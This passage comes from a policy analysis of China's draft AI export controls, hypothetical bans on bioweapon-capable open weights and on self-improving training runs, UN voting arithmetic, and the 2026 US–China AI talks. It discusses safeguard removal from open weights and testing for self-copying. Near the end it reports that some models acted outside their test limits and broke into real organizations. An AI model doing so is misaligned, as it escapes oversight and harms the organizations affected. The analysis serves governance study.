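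Chen Bing's second tier would have required a security assessment for frontier open-source models. The draft includes his tiers but not that assessment. Cheung and Wang's August prediction of tiered governance has therefore come partly true, though the draft restricts open weights less than the scholars wanted.

玉渊谭天 also mentions numerical criteria, such as more than 10^26 operations of training computation (the same figure as California's), more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. The computation and size criteria could each miss a dangerous model. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, well under the size limit, and Z.ai made it better at coding and agentic work solely by fine-tuning the previous version, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Yet Z.ai thought the model risky enough to delay, and a ranking by capability might include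 it.

So far the controls do not seem to have stopped anything. 玉渊谭天 reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both completed registration and gone ahead with open-source release and overseas licensing. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) notes that the companies did not immediately reply to requests for comment.

#### What the draft does to China's complaint about others

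China has long objected that other countries stretch the meaning of national security to deny it technology. Export controls and company blacklists were the main grievance Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) also argued that "export controls and technological blockades" leave less room for cooperation and don't stop AI from spreading. Eleven months later China proposed controls of its own, which the ministry's spokesperson defended by pointing out that every major economy has some.

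After that, China can hardly object to AI export controls in principle. It can still complain, with some justification, that American controls are too broad and single out particular countries. The ministry said its own list targets no country and leaves most AI technology free to export, which AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reported. 玉渊谭天 contrasts the list with a January 2025 American plan to control chips and some model weights by destination, though Washington dropped that plan before it took effect.

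But China's controls also favor some countries over others. The ministry promised "more convenience and support" for exports that WAICO members need for capacity building, technology sharing and joint rule-making. This help would go to Kenya but not to India or Nigeria, which have not joined. The promise is the first concrete advantage of membership that China has offered.

The list also includes 12 solar technologies. The spokesperson justified their inclusion by citing solar power's uses in defence and aerospace, but Cui Fan, a trade scholar cited in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), also spoke of protecting China's economic interests. A developing country that hoped to make its own advanced solar panels could reasonably accuse China of overstretching the concept of national security.

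On balance, the change probably helps efforts to limit catastrophic risk. A government that treated every control as a denial of technology could hardly support a ban on releasing a dangerous model, but China has now accepted in a draft regulation that some AI capabilities are too dangerous to spread. However, China would keep those capabilities itself and deny them only to its partners, who may notice this.

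### Two limits worked through

No Chinese official has proposed either of the following limits in this form. Their drawbacks and the judgments about what a China-led bloc would accept are inferences from the policies and interests described above.

#### A ban on publishing weights that help a novice make a biological weapon

The ban would work in four steps.

1. Testers compare novices who have the model with novices who have only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. They also test a copy with its safeguards removed, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove them.
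2. If the model gives material help towards a biological weapon, the developer may not publish the weights.
3. The developer may still offer the model online, where it can watch for misuse and cut people off.
4. It may publish a version without the dangerous knowledge if that version passes the same tests.

How much China would lose depends mostly on the fourth step. If developers can filter dangerous biology out of the training data without much damage to the models, as the scientists who met in London hoped, China can keep giving away models that are a little worse at biology. If they can't, the ban could block one flagship model after another, since Shanghai AI Laboratory could not rule out biological risk in most models even in 2025. China would then have to offer online access instead. Its export draft doesn't restrict online access, but its partners can already get that from American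 companies.

Under limits on release, a state that uses AI but does not develop it would keep every model it had already downloaded. Its tax office and hospitals could run an older or filtered model, which would be nearly as good for most of their work. Its biologists would lose more and would need some form of vetted access to the full model. If no filtered version existed, ministries that wanted the newest model would have to send their data abroad and trust the supplier not to cut them off. In return, the country would be safer from a man-made epidemic, a protection that matters most where hospitals and laboratories are weak.

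A China-led bloc could probably accept the risk this limit covers and the stage at which it applies, because China's October draft already bans the export of certain pathogen technologies and regulates transfers abroad but not training. The bloc would find the trigger harder to accept. "Material" help to a novice is a low bar, and a government whose flagship models might fail the test would want a higher one, or at least its own testers. Delaying publication until the developer has fixed the problem should be easier to accept than a permanent ban.

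It would be unusually easy for outsiders to check compliance with a limit on open releases. A laboratory in Brazil could download a published model and test it without sending an inspector to China, so the test would not conflict with the principle of non-interference. 玉渊谭天 argues that testing a top model takes far fewer resources than training one, so many more institutions and governments could do it. But published weights cannot be recalled, so a later test could only expose a developer that broke the rule. Prevention would depend on tests before release, probably by Chinese institutions whose results other countries would have to trust.

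#### A ban on training systems that copy or improve themselves without approval

This limit applies earlier, so the developer has more to do during training.

1. The rule defines copying as setting up a working version on other machines, and improvement as building or modifying a system to make it more capable.
2. The developer tests for both abilities at intervals during training, since a test at the end could come too late.
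3. A responsible person approves each copy and each round of improvement, with enough information to refuse.
4. If the system can do either without approval, the developer stops the run.

The third step determines how much the ban slows research. If a manager can approve six months of automated research with one signature, China and everyone else can carry on as before, but research will slow if someone has to review each round properly. The slowdown might seriously affect Chinese laboratories because they are short of computing power, and AI that finds more efficient methods would help make up for the shortage. China would be unlikely to accept the strict version unless American laboratories accepted it too.

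Verification would probably burden China more than the rule itself. Foreign inspectors would have to examine training records and computing clusters, and the October draft treats cluster technology as sensitive enough to control.

A state that only uses AI would lose almost nothing in the short term, because it trains no frontier models and could keep downloading Chinese ones. A local company that adapts Qwen to Swahili approves its own work, so the ban would not affect it. The country might wait longer for better models, but it would face less risk from a system that nobody could stop.

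Open models leave a gap in a ban on self-improving systems. Someone who downloads one can set it to work on improving itself, whatever its original developer promised. GLM-5.3 shows how much an existing model can gain from further training. A serious ban would therefore also have to restrict the weights of models that could improve themselves, and it would then start to disadvantage the states that use them.

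A bloc of China and developing states could easily acknowledge catastrophic risks from AI, because Beijing already warns about loss of control. It could also promise to stop a system that posed such risks, as long as each government judged its own companies. Accepting a limit on training that outsiders could check would be a much bigger change, since China's draft controls deal with exports.

| Sense of strictness | Ban on publishing weapon-capable weights | Ban on training self-copying or self-improving systems |
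|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Trigger | Disputed, because a low bar could catch flagship models | Acceptable only if "approval" stays loose |
| Stage | Release, acceptable | Training, unlikely |
| Consequence | Delay acceptable, permanent ban less so | A promise to stop is possible, an outside order to stop is unlikely |
| Binding force and checks | National law and outside tests of published models are possible | Self-reporting at most |

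Developing states would therefore lose almost nothing by voting for the second limit, but they could not tell whether anyone obeyed it. The first limit would require them to give something up, though some of them could check compliance themselves.

### Proposals that join capacity building to safety

If importing states are to check models, somebody has to help them learn how. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November report for the World Internet Conference, set out a plan that would do so. Contributors came from Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax, and also from Smart Africa, the Arab ICT Organization and Sri Lanka's computer emergency team. Nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai is on the list, although those companies publish some of the strongest open models. The plan has five parts:

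- coordinated safety tests whose results different countries can compare and review;
- ways to check whether developers keep their safety commitments;
- shared reports of incidents, and joint responses to them;
- better rules for agents and open models, so that people can detect risks quickly and trace who is responsible;
- capacity building that gives more countries usable testing tools, standard methods and case studies.

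The last part makes the others possible for poorer states. A country that has the tools can test a model before its hospitals install it. If it finds a danger, it can use the incident system to warn others, and it learns what they find the same way. Aneja was asking for much the same thing at the Geneva Dialogue when pointing out that countries lack the capacity for oversight.

For risks that are widespread and hard to reverse, Zeng and colleagues want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance. They also want people to remain able to take over a system, roll it back or shut it down. These controls suit a model that runs on its developer's servers, but with an open model, nearly all the protection has to come from testing before release.

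The experts also used 22 indicators to assess how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most countries did better on institutions than on testing, verification and accountability. At most seven had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and at most seven had them for managing the open-source ecosystem. The assessment could be used to plan help in phases. A country might begin with incident reporting, then learn to run standard tests and later judge a developer's safety claims itself. Zeng and colleagues did not design the assessment as a ranking or as a condition for access to technology. If China made it a condition, many governments would presumably see it as another barrier to access.

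None of this amounts to a funded programme. The experts state that they speak for no country, and their summary of the plan commits no government to adopt it or pay for it. Of the obvious funding sources, the UN's Global Fund for AI is still a proposal and WAICO has announced no budget. The October draft's special treatment for WAICO members could make it easier to send testing tools abroad, but only by reducing paperwork, and the ministries have not said that safety tools would qualify.

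## Whether a China-led coalition could set catastrophic limits

China and the developing states together have enough votes to pass almost any text on AI in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly cannot make the United States follow it. The United States and China are the two governments with real power over the leading developers. By early December 2026, they had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents and, according to the American side, to keep people involved in military decisions. They had not agreed to any limit on what companies may build.

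### The voting arithmetic

Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly. The G77 lists 134 members, including China, but one of them, Palestine, cannot vote there. A united bloc could therefore cast 133 votes, four more than the 129 needed for a two-thirds majority of all members.

| | Votes | Share of 193 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, if every state votes | 97 | 50% |
| Two-thirds, if every state votes | 129 | 67% |
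| G77 and China | 133 | 69% |
| WAICO's founding members | 38 | 20% |

WAICO's members would need 59 more votes for a simple majority and 91 more for two-thirds.

The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority only for "important questions", such as recommendations on peace and security. Most others need only a simple majority of those voting. Abstentions don't count, so a two-thirds majority means at least twice as many votes for as against. The 2025 draft on AI in nuclear command easily met that threshold, with 118 votes to 9. Russia's November 2026 draft on civilian AI, with 79 to 57, would have fallen far short. Opponents of a text on catastrophic limits would have a good reason to call it a peace and security question, because it would then need two-thirds to pass.

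### What a majority can bind

The UN General Assembly can bind states on the UN's own affairs, such as their contributions to its budget. On almost everything else it can only make recommendations. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. A treaty binds only the states that join it.

The treaty banning nuclear weapons shows how much a large coalition can achieve without the states that have the weapons. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, most of them developing countries, and it took effect in 2021. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so it binds none of them, and no state has given up a warhead because of it. It may still, as its supporters argue, stigmatize the weapons and discourage investment in the companies that make them.

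A resolution on AI would have the same weakness. If 133 governments voted to ban self-replicating systems and the United States refused, American companies could carry on as before. China could still hold its own developers to the ban, but that would restrain only one side of the race. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause unilaterally.

A vote would still have some uses. Legislators in Brazil or Kenya could cite it when writing binding rules on which models their hospitals and ministries may buy, and diplomats could use the adopted text as a starting point for a treaty. China would also find it awkward to let a company build something it had just asked the world to condemn.

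### What each venue can decide

The UN Global Dialogue cannot adopt a threshold for catastrophic risk. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the Dialogue as a place to discuss cooperation and "share best practices and lessons learned". So far, the Dialogue has produced only the co-chairs' summary.

The UN's scientific panel cannot set limits either, but it could help others set them. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Its annual reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no country may have more than two. The Chinese members are Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business. Neither signed any of the first three IDAIS statements, so neither obviously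 represents the scientists behind the Beijing red lines.

The panel warned in July 2026 that safeguards were lagging, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) also reports. That warning describes a general trend, and governments would need something more precise to write into a rule. For instance, if the panel could agree on how to measure whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, negotiators would at least be arguing about the same quantity.

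Governments will take the panel's findings seriously only if they think it is independent. In its statement to the Geneva meeting, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the European Union asked that the panel work "free of any external pressure or influence". CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* observes that many developing countries have put more emphasis on the right of states to shape the panel. If a China-led bloc won more control over the panel, Washington could find its warnings easier to dismiss.

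WAICO's Council has no known power to impose a threshold either.

| Venue | Who takes part | What it can produce | Position of the United States | Covers military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | 193 states | Recommendations | One vote, no veto | Yes |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, companies, civil society | Co-chairs' summary | Rejects UN-led governance | No |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Reviews of research | Voted against the panel in February 2026 | No |
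| WAICO Council | WAICO members, once the agreement is in force | Shared standards and projects | Not a member | No |
| US–China talks | Two governments | Whatever both accept | Full participant | Yes |

### Washington's rejection of UN governance

The Assembly set up the panel and the Dialogue by consensus, so the United States did not force a vote. But a month later, on 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the Security Council that the United States opposed "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He also called existential risk an "ideological fixation". According to CSIS, no other country objected in this way, and the United States stayed away from the Dialogue's launch the next day.

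The Biden administration signed the British AI summit's declaration in 2023 and sponsored a UN resolution on AI in 2024. The Trump administration has sharply changed course. It believes that international rules slow innovation and give China influence, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The administration would rather spread American standards by spreading American technology.

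The United States has not softened towards the UN since then. When it agreed to a regular dialogue with China in September 2026, Kratsios wrote that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

But the administration has set up its own safety review of frontier models before release, which is voluntary at least in name, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. Washington therefore seems to object less to testing models than to letting an international body decide what must be done about the results. China may be the worst sponsor for a limit on American companies, because the administration already regards UN governance as a channel for Chinese influence. The same text might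 do better if Brazil or Kenya proposed it.

### The US–China talks of 2026

The Chinese and US governments held their first formal talks on AI risk in May 2024 and agreed later that year that people should keep control over nuclear weapons. They did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Trump and Xi have since met three times.

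| Meeting | What the American side said | What the Chinese side said |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks on "AI protocols" to keep powerful models from non-state actors | The two will start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "super intelligence" dialogue, next due by November, and a channel for incidents | A communication mechanism for AI incidents, and a dialogue in November |
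| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI | The two should coordinate on AI's security risks and keep it under human control |

#### Beijing and Washington

China's foreign ministry gave no details of the agenda when it announced a U.S.-China AI dialogue in May. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two major AI powers should work together on AI's development and governance. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* ranks AI among the most important subjects that the leaders barely discussed.

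At the September summit, both governments confirmed the incident channel, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The dialogue's title includes "super intelligence," which is Trump's preferred name for AI and doesn't mean that the dialogue is about systems smarter than people.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that neither side has explained which incidents would call for a warning. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that it was also unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel needs a threshold for when to use it. If the two governments agreed on what makes an incident serious, they would have set a joint threshold for AI danger, though crossing it would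 require only a phone call.

The talks also run alongside trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American team, and the two teams discussed AI during economic consultations just before the September summit. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) gives the Chinese account. The scientists who met in Venice had asked governments to keep AI safety separate from their wider rivalry. Because the same officials handle tariffs, chips and AI risk, either side could be tempted to trade a safety measure for something else.

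#### Shenzhen

Bessent described American aims for the dialogue on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides would share testing methods and warn each other about serious incidents. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a fuller version of the same story, specifies that the methods were for testing advanced models before release. It also reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

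Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A drone that chose and struck a single truck on its own would break the broader rule but perhaps not the narrower one.

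The Chinese account doesn't settle the question. In Xinhua's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi speaks of human control over AI in general and does not mention military decisions. Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

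There are also reports of a wider agreement, but BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) does not say what the guardrails are. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation. It is unclear whether the dialogue itself held the session planned for November.

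The year's results are slight by the five senses of strictness. The military understanding may apply to an important use of AI, but nobody can verify it, and it does not cover training or release. The incident channel would carry a warning only after something had gone wrong.

### The end-of-2026 deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to reach an agreement by the end of the year. By early December they had not done so, and there was no public sign that they were negotiating one.

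Three decisions from the autumn come closest to setting catastrophic limits. Trump and Xi's understanding would be a red line on how AI is used, but it is known only from one side's description and has no enforcement. The states that discussed autonomous weapons in November gave themselves until 2028 to develop regulations. China's draft ban on exporting AI that writes malicious code concerns a dangerous capability, but it is one country's rule and would cover only exports.

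Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A breakthrough there is unlikely, since the United States, as host, has asked the G20 to leave AI alone. The campaign's deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement. It was optimistic to allow only fifteen months for an enforceable international agreement, so a missed deadline would be weak evidence about whether governments will ever accept red lines.

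### The coalition as leverage for Beijing

A coalition that cannot bind the United States might still help China negotiate with it. If a hundred governments had already endorsed a limit, China could present the limit as more than an attempt to slow a rival, and the United States would do some harm to its reputation by refusing.

Some evidence suggests that world opinion matters in these talks, but mostly for China. A former Biden administration official told ChinaTalk that Beijing at first had no interest in discussing AI safety with Washington, but changed its approach after realizing that the world was looking to the two strongest countries for leadership and that it would give up little by talking. For the coalition to work as leverage, the same pressure would have to move Washington, which has been willing to vote in the minority with only one other country on its side.

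Some Chinese experts want the two tracks to support each other. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that AI governance must include the Global South and cannot become a closed club of a few powers, and that China would not accept risk rules defined by the United States alone. Beijing pursued both tracks in late 2025, according to AI Safety in China, when Xi told Trump that their countries had good prospects for cooperation on AI while his government promoted WAICO elsewhere. China evidently sees no conflict between the tracks, but that doesn't show that one strengthened the other.

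The events of November count against the leverage argument. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent. Beijing would probably most like to use any influence it has gained to get relief from chip controls, but WAICO's 38 members did not help it get any. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions neither WAICO nor developing countries.

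The incident channel also has a simpler explanation than pressure from the Global South. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Moonshot acted outside the limits of their tests, and some broke into real organizations. After that, both governments had reason to want a warning system.

If China did gain leverage, it might not use it to seek limits on catastrophic AI risks. Its complaints about technology barriers are older and more specific than its warnings about loss of control, and its partners share those complaints.

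### A settlement between the two powers

Washington and Beijing have reached all their agreements on AI risk since 2024 through direct talks. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential think tank in Beijing, argues that only these two countries have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead the world towards an effective framework. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommends narrow work on shared risks, such as exchanges on safety testing and a channel for incidents. The two governments have since announced plans for both.

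Many American specialists also want to keep the talks small. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends exchanging technical practices rather than negotiating anything like an arms-control treaty, and leaving export controls and open-source policy out of the talks. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire doubts that Beijing will negotiate on safety in good faith and recommends putting maximum pressure on it through chip controls. Trump has rejected calls to slow frontier development, including those from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. The record is therefore good evidence that the two powers will proceed without a coalition, but it offers little support for expecting them to agree on strict limits.

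The United States and China may need other countries' help before long. Bessent said in May that their talks were meant to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. A criminal group can download a Chinese open-weight model in any country and run it on rented computers in another. The two governments could restrict new releases, but police, cloud companies and gene-synthesis firms elsewhere would have to deal with the models already in circulation.

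A deal on those terms could also hurt developing countries, because the American aim would be hard to meet without restricting the strongest open-weight models. Kenya or Indonesia could lose access to a model through negotiations they were not part of. Cai warns that security should not become an excuse for restricting open-source models and cloud services.

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it, but they needed other countries to join. Those countries gave up the right to build a bomb, and in return the treaty recognized their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, proposes a similar sequence for AI, taking the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons first to Britain, France and Russia, and then to the UN. Developing states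 would have little say over the limit itself, but they could ask for a lot in return for applying it, such as filtered models and help with testing.
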